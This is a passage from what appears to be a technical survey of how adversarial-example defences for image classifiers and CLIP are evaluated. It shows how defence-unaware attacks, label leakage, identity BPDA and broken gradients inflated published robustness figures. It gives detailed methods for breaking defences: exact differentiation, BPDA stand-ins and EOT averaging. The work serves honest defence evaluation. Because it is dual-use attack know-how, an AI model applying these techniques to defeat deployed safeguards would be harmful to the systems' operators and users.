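Random noise of the same size as the counterattack barely helps, so TTC's gain comes from the optimisation. But at 1/255, crops and flips achieve most of the same gain without any optimisation, though their results varied by about four points from run to run. Evidently many perturbations made for plain CLIP stop working once the image is cropped or mirrored, since the attacker had no reason to make them withstand those changes.

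Averages over datasets also hide how much a defence achieves on each one. The tissue scans come in two classes, and plain CLIP gets 52.0% of them right without an attack, about the same as random guessing. The attack reduces this to 0.1% and TTC restores it to 52.9%. A defence that ignored CLIP's answer and guessed at random would do nearly as well, yet this dataset supplies 3.3 of the 36.5 points that TTC adds to the average.

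Average clean accuracy needs the same care. It falls by only 1.8 points at two steps, but on ImageNet, the largest of the general photograph collections, accuracy drops from 59.7% to 49.4%. Random noise alone leaves it at 59.3%, so the gate must be triggering the counterattack on many clean images. Accuracy on the satellite photographs rises by 10.7 points, and noise alone produces the same rise. Without that dataset, the average loss would be about 2.5 points.

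The comparison with fine-tuned models is the most likely to mislead. PMG-AFT's 28.76% comes from an attack on PMG-AFT itself, which has no operation around the model, so an attacker with the weights has full knowledge of the defence. TTC's 39.17% comes from an attack on a model without TTC. The table therefore doesn't show that TTC is more robust than fine-tuning.

Xing and colleagues also added TTC to the fine-tuned models, but computed the attacks against those models without TTC. Robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 28.76% to 30.81% for PMG-AFT and from 20.00% to 33.85% for FARE. They attribute the small gain on PMG-AFT to fine-tuning having made the encoder less sensitive to pixel changes, which limits the counterattack's effect.

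### The successors

Most later methods are meant to fix one of two weaknesses in TTC: the gate is crude, and the counterattack has something to move away from but no target to move towards.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, address the search. Their method, DOC, adds to each gradient step a random component at right angles to the gradient and carries momentum over from earlier steps, so that the counterattack explores more widely. It also replaces the hard threshold with a gradual one based on the average over several noisy copies. At 4/255 and under ten-step PGD, robust accuracy is 31.02%, compared with 21.22% for TTC in the same experiments. An ablation assigns nearly all of this gain to the wider search, while the new gate mainly recovers clean accuracy. (The paper describes adversarial images as shifting more under noise, the reverse of what Xing's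 group found, but its formula counterattacks hardest when the image shifts least, which agrees with them.)

FPT-Noise, by Deng and colleagues, measures how far the embedding shifts under noise of 4/255 and of 32/255, and treats a large difference between the two shifts as a sign of an attack. It sets the strength of the counter-noise separately for each image, then averages over crops and flips. Its robust accuracy under PGD at 1/255 is 55.11%.

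*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR) directs the counterattack towards a target embedding. It blurs the image with a low-pass filter and compares the embeddings of the original and blurred versions. If they are similar, it leaves the image unchanged. Otherwise, it uses a few optimisation steps to alter the image so that its embedding moves towards the blurred version's and away from its original one. The paper reports an average gain of 18.1 points over earlier defences under APGD. Malik and colleagues' *ReACT-CLIP* edits the embedding directly, without optimisation.

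For each of these headline numbers, it is worth checking which loss the attacker maximised:

- Jiang's group use PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has a different loss. All three maximise the loss of plain CLIP. One passage in the supplement draws conclusions about "adaptive and strong adversarial attacks", but the experiments behind it only raise the budget to 8/255.
- Deng's and Malik's groups also compute their attacks on plain CLIP.
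- CSR defines the attack by a formula that contains the plain encoder and no filter or correction. On that definition, the 18.1-point gain is another defence-unaware result.

The rise from 20% to 30% and beyond therefore shows that defences have become better at undoing perturbations made for a different system. CSR gives some reason to expect its filter to help against an attacker who knows about it. It found that an attack confined to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do the damage that a high-frequency attack did with 2/255, and left visible wavy patterns. If an attacker had to confine a perturbation in this way to get past the filter, knowing about the filter would be of limited use. Testing whether this is necessary requires an attack that includes the filter in its objective.

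A defence-unaware test can also reverse the usual ranking of attacks, because an attack that does more damage to $f$ can be easier for $T$ to detect. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, plain CLIP classifies 2.70% of images correctly under PGD and 0.07% under AutoAttack. With FPT-Noise, accuracy is 55.11% under PGD and 56.86% under AutoAttack. They explain that AutoAttack changes the length of the embedding more, which makes the attack easier for their method to detect.

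The papers also disagree on TTC's result under AutoAttack. Deng and colleagues report 6.89% at 1/255, while the TTC baseline in Jiang and colleagues' ablation scores 21.97% at 4/255, which should be the harder test. Deng and colleagues' table may be part of the problem. Its figures for Hedge Defense are identical to those for undefended CLIP, including clean accuracy, as if the defence had not been running.

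### When robust accuracy exceeds clean accuracy

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, report by far the highest numbers of this group. Their method leaves the pixels alone and corrects the embedding. It makes five altered copies of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees either way, and computes the difference, or drift, between the embedding $v$ of the original and the embedding $v_i$ of each copy:

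$$d_i = v - v_i, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i$$

If the drifts point in roughly the same direction (an average cosine above 0.85 with $\bar d$), ATAC treats the image as attacked and replaces $v$ with $v + 7\bar d$, rescaled to unit length. The idea is that mirroring and rotation partly undo an attack, so the drifts of an attacked image line up along the path back to the right answer, while those of a clean image scatter. But the formula as printed moves the embedding away from the altered copies, which doesn't fit this explanation, so the sign is worth checking when rebuilding the method.

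The multiplier of 7 is large. As the multiplier grows, the rescaled embedding approaches the direction of the drift, so the system's classification depends more on the drift than on the picture. This would fit the finding that accuracy hardly changes once the multiplier is above 3.

Against ten-step PGD at 4/255, ATAC averages 80.94% accuracy over 13 datasets, compared with 19.74% for TTC. ATAC's clean accuracy is 60.20%. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classifies 91.80% of attacked images and 79.39% of clean ones. On Country211, where the task is to sort photographs by country, it correctly classifies 65.55% of attacked images and 16.45% of clean ones. Su and Balogh say that robust accuracy sometimes exceeds clean accuracy, but in their main table it does so on all 13 datasets.

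True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker is always allowed to leave an image unchanged and so succeeds on any image the system already gets wrong. When a table reports robust accuracy above clean accuracy, the attack has helped the system classify some images correctly, and the evaluator has counted this as robustness. The evaluator can easily fix this by counting an image as broken if the system misclassifies either the original or the altered version. This correction alone lowers ATAC's average from 80.94% to at most 60.20%.

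True robust accuracy also cannot rise as the attacker's budget grows, because every change permitted at 1/255 is still permitted at 4/255. But ATAC's measured accuracy rises from 59.99% at 1/255 to 80.94% at 4/255.

A fainter version of the same warning sign appears on the two-class tissue scans at 1/255, where Jiang and colleagues measured 65.06% accuracy for TTC under attack and 53.11% without one. DOC also did better under attack. This doesn't show in the averages, where clean accuracy is comfortably higher. But passing the check of having higher clean accuracy proves little, because TTC's average passes easily even though the attacker knew nothing about TTC.

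### How the attack gives away the answer

Su and Balogh noticed the anomaly and tested an explanation. The attacker uses the true label $y$ to compute the gradient, and the leading term of that gradient, $(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y$, lowers the score of the correct class. This term grows to full strength as the attack succeeds and $p_y$ falls towards zero, so PGD keeps pushing the embedding away from the correct class's text until its steps run out. The perturbation thus contains a direction pointing away from the right answer, and a defence that can estimate this direction only has to reverse it.

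This explains how ATAC can be right about pictures that CLIP cannot recognise. Suppose CLIP labels a photograph from Chile as Peru. The attacker knows the correct label and pushes the embedding away from "Chile". ATAC reverses the push and answers "Chile", using the attacker's knowledge. On Country211, accuracy is 49 percentage points higher on attacked photographs than on untouched ones, so at least 49 of every 100 photographs must be classified wrongly when untouched and correctly when attacked.

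Su and Balogh tested the explanation by varying how much the perturbation reveals about the label. They used 4,000 images from each of six datasets, on which ATAC's clean accuracy averages about 58%. Every attack in the table targets plain CLIP.

| Attack | Accuracy of plain CLIP | Accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
| PGD, stopped at the first misclassification | 0.03% | 54.13% |
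| Largest possible shift of the embedding, no label used | 10.04% | 37.51% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.21% | 35.44% |

ATAC loses 27 points against an attack that stops as soon as CLIP is wrong, and so doesn't keep pushing the image away from the true class. It loses more than 40 points against each of two other attacks. One only maximises the shift of the embedding and uses no label. The other pulls the image towards a class the attacker chooses, so reversing it leads away from that class but doesn't reveal which of the others is right. The paper states that robust accuracy above clean accuracy "completely disappears" in the weaker-label settings. This is nearly right, but on DTD, a set of textures, ATAC still scores 49.73% against the early-stopped attack and 38.46% on clean images.

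The result at 127.5/255 shows most clearly that these figures do not measure robustness. With that budget, an attacker can move every pixel to the middle of the brightness range, turning every picture into the same grey rectangle. Because ATAC's transformations are fixed, it would have to give every altered picture the same answer, so it could be right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. Under PGD with this budget, it scored 98.25%. Su and Balogh ran the experiment to check that a larger attack leaks more, and they confirmed that it does.

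The ATAC paper offers as partial reassurance that ATAC still matches or beats most of the other defences under the modified attacks. But the other defences were measured against the standard attack, and nobody knows how they would have fared against one designed for them.

The targeted attacker still knows nothing about ATAC, since choosing a target class requires no knowledge of any defence. On plain CLIP, a targeted attack works almost as well as an untargeted one. So even if the attacker never learns of the defence, ATAC's robust accuracy on these six datasets is at most 35%, not 81%. It is lower if some images that survive the targeted attack are misclassified under one of the others.

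ATAC scores 60.23% at 4/255 on the same six datasets under AutoAttack. This does not establish how well it withstands targeted attacks, even though the version of AutoAttack that Su and Balogh used includes them. The standard implementation runs its attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. The first attack is untargeted and succeeds on nearly all images against undefended CLIP, so very few probably reached the targeted attacks.

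### What the number is good for

A defence-unaware figure measures protection against inputs made for the undefended model. If an attacker alters images by up to 1/255 per pixel, using ten steps of untargeted PGD on the public CLIP model, a system running TTC classifies about 39% of them correctly, compared with about 3% for CLIP alone.

This is a real benefit against images that nobody tailored to the system, such as those altered years before the defence existed. An operator who expects such images can weigh the gain against the loss of clean accuracy and speed. With two steps, TTC lowers average clean accuracy by about 1.8 points. Su and Balogh timed the five-step version at 20.7 seconds per thousand images, compared with 3.6 for plain CLIP.

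A result measured against an attacker who ignores the defence shows protection only against the attack tested and others that leave similar traces. ATAC's accuracy fell from 81% to 35% when the attacker's goal changed, so anyone reporting such a result has to state the attacker's objective as well as the budget and number of steps. Attacks designed around TTC and ATAC remove most of the accuracy reported for each.

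## Computing gradients through preprocessing and test-time optimisation

To attack a defended system, an attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image they submit. Running the underlying model backwards gives something slightly different: the gradient with respect to the image that comes out of the defence. The chain rule connects the two. Write $u = T(x)$ for the image after the defence has altered it, and $J(x)$ for the Jacobian of the defence, a table whose entry $\partial T_i/\partial x_j$ is the rate at which output pixel $i$ changes with input pixel $j$. Then

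$$\nabla_x L\big(f(T(x)), y\big) = J(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = T(x)}$$

The second factor is the underlying model's ordinary input gradient, taken at $T(x)$ instead of $x$. Multiplying it by the transposed Jacobian gives the gradient with respect to the original pixels. A defence-unaware attack gets both factors wrong, because it takes the gradient at $x$ and leaves out the Jacobian. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the full Jacobian would have about 22.7 billion entries, but software computes the product without building the matrix, working backwards through the defence one operation at a time. This requires every operation to have a usable derivative.

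In the two-number example, the defence replaces $(a, b)$ with $(a-b, b)$ and the classifier's gradient is $(2, 1)$. The chain rule gives

$$J^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the gradient that the informed attacker used to break the defence.

### How a defence breaks the gradient

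Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight evenly spaced brightness levels. Pixels at 99, 100 and 101 all become 109. The derivative of this rounding is zero except where the output jumps, where it is undefined. PGD therefore receives a zero gradient for every pixel and never leaves its starting point, so the evaluator measures accuracy on effectively unattacked images. The defence may still be easy to break. Lowering a pixel from 92 to 91 changes its rounded value from 109 to 73, so rounding can magnify a small change even though the gradient is zero. JPEG compression has the same problem, because it converts blocks of the image into frequency components and then rounds them.

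Defences that optimise at test time cause a different kind of trouble. Suppose the defence starts from $u_0 = x$ and takes $N$ steps that lower some objective $G$, with step size $\eta$. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, work out the derivative of each step:

$$u_{t+1} = u_t - \eta\,\nabla G(u_t), \qquad \frac{\partial u_{t+1}}{\partial u_t} = I - \eta H_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $G$ at $u_t$. The Jacobian of the whole defence is the product of $N$ such matrices. If each of 40 steps multiplies some component of the gradient by 0.8, about 0.01% of it remains. If each multiplies it by 1.2, it grows nearly 1,500-fold. PGD uses only the sign of each component, so shrinking them all equally has no effect unless they round to zero. But components that grow dominate the rest, and the resulting direction may be useful only for an extremely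 small step.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that a defence has made useless in such ways. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because of rounding. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations. Stochastic gradients come from random operations, and the attacker handles them by averaging over many random draws (EOT). Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues re-examined relied on one of these effects, and their attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. *Keep It Real* (2025), which attacks defences that purify images by compressing them, states that making gradients hard to compute does not by itself make a model robust.

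### Differentiating exactly

The first choice is to compute the true gradient whenever one exists. The usual obstacle is memory, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, studied a purifier that takes 1,500 steps and found that standard backpropagation ran out of graphics memory beyond 150. They instead used gradient checkpointing, which saves only the image at each step and recomputes the step's internal results during the backward pass. This takes about twice as long, but the graphics memory needed no longer grows with the number of steps. The result matched the ordinary gradient to within about one part in a million.

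Evaluators took years to compute exact gradients through DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise in many small steps. *ADBM* (2024) recounts the history. DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which needs little memory but gives an approximate gradient that later work found to be flawed. A second group approximated the denoising loop better but still didn't compute the full gradient. A third used checkpointing, but with too few attack steps or random draws. DiffPure's designers had reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With exact gradients, Du and colleagues measured 42.75% on their own sample of 510 images.

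Exact differentiation can also fail without an error message. When the machine-learning library PyTorch computes the defence's inner gradient $\nabla G(u_t)$, later differentiation treats the result as a constant by default, even though it depends on the image. The purification still works, but in the attacker's gradient each factor $I - \eta H_t$ becomes $I$, so the Jacobian of the whole loop becomes the identity. To prevent this, the evaluator has to set the `create_graph` option. Averaging over more random draws doesn't help, because every draw is missing the same term.

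Wesego and Rooshenas trace the published robustness of CLIPure to this mistake. The reported accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 91.1% for the version that moves the image embedding towards "a photo of a" and 88.0% for a diffusion-based version. Both fell to 0.0% when the missing term was restored. Wesego and Rooshenas are promoting a rival defence, but others can easily check the code for the mistake. Zhang and colleagues, who designed CLIPure, themselves write that purification without a new computational graph obfuscates gradients and does not give a genuine adaptive attack.

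The measured accuracy of the rival defence, TARO, also depends on how the evaluators compute the gradient. Its basic two-scale version has 88.27% accuracy in the main comparison, where the attack uses a one-step approximation to the loop's gradient. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the complete loop on 128 images, accuracy fell to 71.09%. The accuracy of a hybrid version, which adds a model of adversarial perturbations, hardly changed, going from 86.91% to 87.50%.

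### Using a stand-in for the derivative

If some operation has no useful derivative, the attacker can substitute one. In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, the attacker runs the real defence forwards and uses a similar, smoother function only when computing the gradient. The simplest stand-in is the identity, which pretends that the defence passes the image through unchanged:

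$$\nabla_x L\big(f(T(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = T(x)}$$

The identity approximates rounding well. The true slope of rounding is zero almost everywhere, but over several levels the output rises about as fast as the input, so the identity gives the right overall slope. Individual attack steps may be slightly wrong, and the attack may need more of them.

Input transformations were among the first defences this method broke. Guo and colleagues (2018) had proposed cropping and rescaling, reduced bit depth, JPEG compression, image quilting, and a method that drops random pixels and restores them smoothly. The strongest kept over 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly classified. Athalye and colleagues attacked bit-depth reduction and JPEG using the identity function as the stand-in, and combined BPDA with averaging to attack quilting and pixel restoration. Even against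 the strongest defence, at the smallest budget in the original paper, they made the model assign every image a class they had chosen and reduced accuracy to 0%.

An approximation closer to the real preprocessing can work better than the identity. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, and the classifier is trained on these rows. The identity doesn't apply here because a row and a single brightness value have different numbers of entries. Athalye's group ran the real encoding forwards but replaced each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp when computing gradients backwards. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, where the designers' own attack had left 50%. Attacks that used the ramp in both directions were many times less effective.

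The two-number example shows how BPDA can fail. If the attacker uses the identity as the stand-in, the gradient is $(2, 1)$ again, so the attack is the same as the unaware one and fails. More steps don't help, because the approximate gradient is the same everywhere. An evaluator could truthfully report that the defence withstood an adaptive attack, even though an attack using the exact gradient breaks it within the same budget.

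The identity attack can even raise the correct answer's score. If the defence replaced $(a, b)$ with $(a-2b, b)$, the true gradient would be $(2, -3)$, and the attack would raise that score from 0.60 to 0.85. In general, if $v$ is the model's gradient at $T(x)$, a small step $s$ changes the defended loss by about $v^{\top} J s$. When $J$ is close to the identity, a small step along the signs of $v$ will raise the loss, but for other Jacobians the change may be small or negative.

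A purifier may alter an image very little and still have a Jacobian far from the identity. If it works as intended, it returns nearly the same image with or without a small perturbation, so its output hardly responds to the changes available to the attacker. Identity BPDA assumes that these changes pass through in full, so a failed attack is no evidence that the purifier is robust. An attack that succeeds still proves the defence is vulnerable, because the evaluator tests the final image on the real defence.

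Du and colleagues compared exact gradients with BPDA in attacks on three purifiers on CIFAR-10. Each attack ran for 100 steps with a budget of 8/255 and averaged over 20 random draws.

| Purifier | No attack | BPDA | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion (DiffPure) | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model, 1,500 steps | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

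The BPDA column overstates robust accuracy by more than 40 points in every row. Hill had helped design the energy-based defence, whose original evaluation used BPDA and reported 54.9%. The group retrained the defence's purifier with a smoother activation function before attacking it, so the 6.08% applies to the retrained version. BPDA gave similar results on the original and retrained purifiers.

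Identity BPDA is still a common test for purifiers. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) calls it a popular adaptive attack and explains that it treats purification as the identity function because exact gradients take too much time and memory. Readers who see "BPDA" in a results table should check what the attack substituted for the purifier when computing gradients, since an exact gradient may have been available.

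### Using intermediate steps or a cheaper version

Between the identity and the exact gradient, an attacker can use the images that the defence produces along the way. If $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are these intermediate images, the attacker averages the model's gradient over them:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \nabla_u L\big(f(u_t), y\big)$$

This still ignores the Jacobian, but it pushes the whole purification path towards images the model misclassifies, instead of relying on the gradient at the end point. *DiffAttack* (2023) uses a related idea against diffusion purifiers. It adds a loss that disturbs the reconstruction and is less prone to vanishing gradients than the classification loss.

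An attacker can also compute the attack on a faster version of the defence and then test it on the full one. If the deployed purifier takes 20 steps, for example, the attacker's copy may take only five, which shortens the chain of derivatives and saves time. A different purifier can also work. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) computed perturbations on one diffusion purifier and found that they transferred to a group of others. An attacker who doesn't know which purifier a system uses may therefore be able to use another one as a substitute.

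### Nine defences, measured again

Croce and colleagues used these techniques on nine defences, choosing a suitable attack for each. The table gives the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 that the designers reported, the robust accuracy that Croce's group measured, and the robust accuracy of the underlying model without the defence. The perturbation budget is 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255.

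| Defence | What it does at test time | Reported | Re-measured | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | passes the features through a layer designed for stability | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control | adds corrections to internal activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Hedge Defense | raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-Adversary | strengthens the model's current answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
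| SOAP | makes the answers on two altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | takes one step towards images that a second network judges clean | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-purifier | lowers a detector's estimate that the image is adversarial | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purification | restores consistency between altered copies | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adaptive Denoising Purification | adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

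The closed-loop control paper had reported 50%. Croce's group obtained the 34.5% by repeating the original kind of test on a model they trained themselves.

The robustness figures for all nine defences fell. Five of the defences were applied to models that adversarial training had already made robust, and none of these defences added robustness. Of the other four, only Adaptive Denoising Purification was still substantially more robust than its underlying model, and it multiplied inference time by 176. Its designers had attacked it with identity BPDA, although every part of the defence was differentiable. Croce's group differentiated through it and averaged the gradients over 200 random draws.

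SOAP, by Shi and colleagues (2020), had the largest gap between its claimed accuracy and its accuracy under a stronger attack. It adjusts the image for five steps so that the model gives similar answers on two altered copies, repeats this with eleven different limits on the adjustment, and keeps the result with the lowest disagreement. Choosing the best of eleven runs is another operation without a smooth derivative. The reported accuracy of 51.02% was measured using a single-step attack on the underlying model. Croce's group ran APGD for 1,000 steps with gradients averaged over the intermediate images, which reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

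Anti-Adversary strengthens the model's current answer even when it is wrong, so the defended system makes the same decision as the underlying model on every image, apart from rare numerical effects. The defence makes the model confident almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and hinders attacks that rely on gradients or scores. Croce's group used RayS, which sees only the top label, with up to 10,000 queries per image. Accuracy under this attack was 66.6% with or without the defence. The designers of Anti-Adversary had also tried label-only attacks, but these left 86.0% accuracy in both cases, close to the 88.0% on clean images, which suggests that the designers ran the attacks wrongly or stopped them too soon.

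Even the 66.6% is a loose bound, because perturbations computed on the underlying model reduced accuracy to 63.7% with or without Anti-Adversary. A defence-unaware attack works well here because a defence that never changes the model's decisions can't undo a successful attack.

The designers of closed-loop control argued that an adaptive attack on it was infeasible. Croce's group treated the optimised corrections as constants and computed the gradient of the final pass through the network. PGD then reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%. A similar shortcut, taken by accident, had made CLIPure's accuracy under attack appear to be above 88%. Ignoring how a correction depends on the image can therefore be harmless when evaluating one defence but hide the complete failure of another, and the evaluator can't tell from a failed attack which case applies.

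### Defences that make the model weaker

SODEF, Hedge Defense, AID-purifier and contrastive purification all scored below their underlying models. Both scores in each comparison are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so strictly the comparison shows that a defence weakened its model only if the underlying model's score is close to its true robust accuracy. This is plausible for adversarially trained models under AutoAttack. AID-purifier lost 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100, but the other losses in the table are one or two points, on about 1,000 images. Croce and colleagues tried Hedge Defense on three models, and it weakened one and made practically no difference to the other two.

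A defence that changes the image can itself cause misclassifications. Hedge Defense may change each pixel by up to 8/255, the same limit as the attacker's. It can push a correctly classified image near the decision boundary over to the wrong side, and an attacker who knows this can move images to where the defence will do so.

AID-purifier did seem to help on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the underlying model had only 10.5% robust accuracy. With the purifier added, robust accuracy was 62.0% against perturbations computed without taking the defence into account, 29.1% against a direct attack, and 25.0% against a longer direct attack. Croce's group point out that ordinary adversarial training gives more than 40% on the same data.

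### Errors that hid the weakness

Several of the inflated figures came from a misuse of AutoAttack. Designers ran it on the underlying model and passed the resulting images through the defence. But by default, AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails or when the model already misclassifies the image. SODEF's underlying model withstands AutoAttack on 53.9% of images, so more than half of the images passed to the defence were unmodified.

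When Croce's group repeated the test with images from AutoAttack, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9%, apparently well above that of its underlying model. They then used APGD to find the highest-loss perturbation for every image, including those the underlying model still classified correctly, and SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%. A perturbation that just fails against the underlying model may succeed once the defence has moved the image a little further. Using APGD in the same way lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 63.9% for contrastive purification and from 69.2% to 65.9% for Hedge Defense. None of these attacks took the defence into account.

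Nearly every attack on undefended CLIP succeeds, so AutoAttack returns few clean images. But once AutoAttack has made the model misclassify an image, it doesn't try to increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Images that only just fool CLIP are easier for a defence to correct, which is another reason not to treat AutoAttack on the underlying model as the strongest available test.

The designers of SOAP also overlooked a warning in their own results, where a single-step attack often did more damage than PGD. An iterated attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so it should never do worse when both attacks target the defended system. If it does, the gradient is probably misleading. (When both target the underlying model, the iterated attack may instead have overfitted to that model, in which case the evaluator still hasn't found the worst case.) Athalye and colleagues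 list related signs: gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss, and a much larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

### The recommended order of tests

Croce and colleagues recommend the following sequence for defences that optimise at test time:

1. Transfer attacks that work on the underlying model, and consider other models as sources too. Pass on the highest-loss perturbation for each image even if it failed.
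2. Check with black-box attacks that the defended system really is more robust than the underlying model. They suggest RayS and Square, which uses scores.
3. Attack the full defence with APGD, using several losses and restarts.
4. If the gradients fail, combine APGD with BPDA and try several stand-ins, including the average over intermediate images.
5. If the defence is random, use EOT or fix the random seed at each attack step.
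6. Design an attack for this particular defence, and check that it does more damage than the attacks that ignore the defence.

The last check would have been useful for AID-purifier and contrastive purification. Their designers tried adaptive attacks but found them no stronger than the others, which they could have taken as a sign that the attacks were faulty. Croce's group also asks designers to weigh any gain against the extra computing time.

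### Sabre and its four versions

Two years after these recommendations, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted Sabre, a preprocessing defence that filters each input before an adversarially trained classifier sees it. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found the warning signs in the published tables. A hundred steps of PGD were less effective than one step of the fast gradient sign method. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD. Sabre also reportedly kept about 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image the same grey.

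The first public version of the code was already differentiable, but the evaluation wrapped it in BPDA, which approximated it with the identity function on the backward pass and so replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Sabre's designers then added a rounding step that the paper had not described, with a custom formula meant to make it differentiable. A mistake in the formula gave it a slightly negative slope almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from adversarial examples. This time Carlini added a BPDA wrapper. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded on every image, though he had to train the model himself because the designers had not released theirs. On handwritten digits, where the new step turned every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded on 21% of images, compared with 13% in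 an earlier published result for black-and-white rounding alone.

A third version, released with a trained CIFAR-10 model, rounded to eight levels without smoothing. The gradient was exactly zero, and the defence appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini deleted the line of code that did the rounding while computing the attack, restored it for the final test, and measured 0% robust accuracy.

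The fourth version contained no rounding, but PGD now raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed every step by negating the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%. He doesn't explain why the gradient pointed the wrong way. He sent the designers the adversarial images, but they didn't confirm the result.

In their reply, the designers say they used BPDA only to ensure differentiability regardless of implementation details. They had understood "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input, and they left attacks designed for Sabre to future work. They also considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model, which covered only white-box attackers. Carlini answers that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it and look only at the loss. The needless wrapper, the faulty slope, the zero gradient and the reversed gradient would not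 have affected an attack that uses only labels.

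## Attacking random and generative preprocessing

An attacker can compute the exact gradient through a random defence and still fail, because the gradient is for one random draw and the defender will use another. Suppose a defence rotates each image by a random angle before classifying it. An attacker who has read the code knows the distribution of angles but can't predict the next one without the state of the defender's random number generator. In some evaluations, the attacker has this information too. *PurSAMERE* (2026), for example, tests a purifier with a fixed random seed that the attacker knows.

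### Averaging over draws

An attacker who can't predict the draw maximises the average loss over all of them. Expectation over transformation (EOT) rests on a simple identity for the gradient of that average:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{r\sim R}\Big[L\big(f(T_r(x)),y\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{r\sim R}\Big[\nabla_x L\big(f(T_r(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

The two sides are equal because the probability of each draw doesn't depend on the image. With three equally likely angles, the average loss is a third of the sum of three losses, and its gradient is a third of the sum of three gradients. Most defences have far too many possible draws to add up, so at each PGD step the attacker samples $k$ of them:

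$$\hat g_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L\big(f(T_{r_j}(x)),y\big)$$

This estimate is right on average. If the gradient at a pixel has standard deviation $s$ across draws, the typical error of an estimate from $k$ draws is $s/\sqrt{k}$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and the sign is hardest to estimate when the gradient is small. If a pixel's gradient has a true average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are normally distributed, one draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 67%, 100 draws to 84% and 400 draws to 98%.

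Errors also cancel across steps, so an attack may need fewer draws than this suggests. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated published EOT attacks with a single draw per step. The original attack on random resizing and padding always succeeded using 1,000 steps of 30 draws, or 30,000 gradients per image, but plain PGD also always succeeded with 200. Averaging within each step helped only against heavier randomness. When the defence added strong Gaussian noise, a targeted attack with 100 steps of ten draws succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw.

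### How many draws are enough

Evaluators typically use 10 to 30 draws per step, according to *Stochastic Security* (2020), which introduced the energy-based purifier that Du and colleagues re-measured. No single number suits every defence, because $s$ varies between them. The safest course is to keep doubling the number of draws and steps until accuracy stops falling, and to measure accuracy on fresh draws.

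An attacker may be using too few draws if two gradient estimates from separate sets of draws differ in sign at many pixels (chance alone would give 50% agreement), or if an image fools the system on the draws used to build it but not on new ones. The final check also needs enough draws. *Stochastic Security* treats the defended classifier as the average over all draws, and requires an attacker to approximate that average well before claiming success.

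### The Barrage of Random Transforms

In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which picks image transformations from a pool of 25, including noise, blurring, colour changes and cropping, and applies them in random order and at random strength. They reported robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training. BaRT doesn't strictly leave the weights unchanged, because the classifier has to learn from transformed images, but the attacker faces the same problem as with defences that do.

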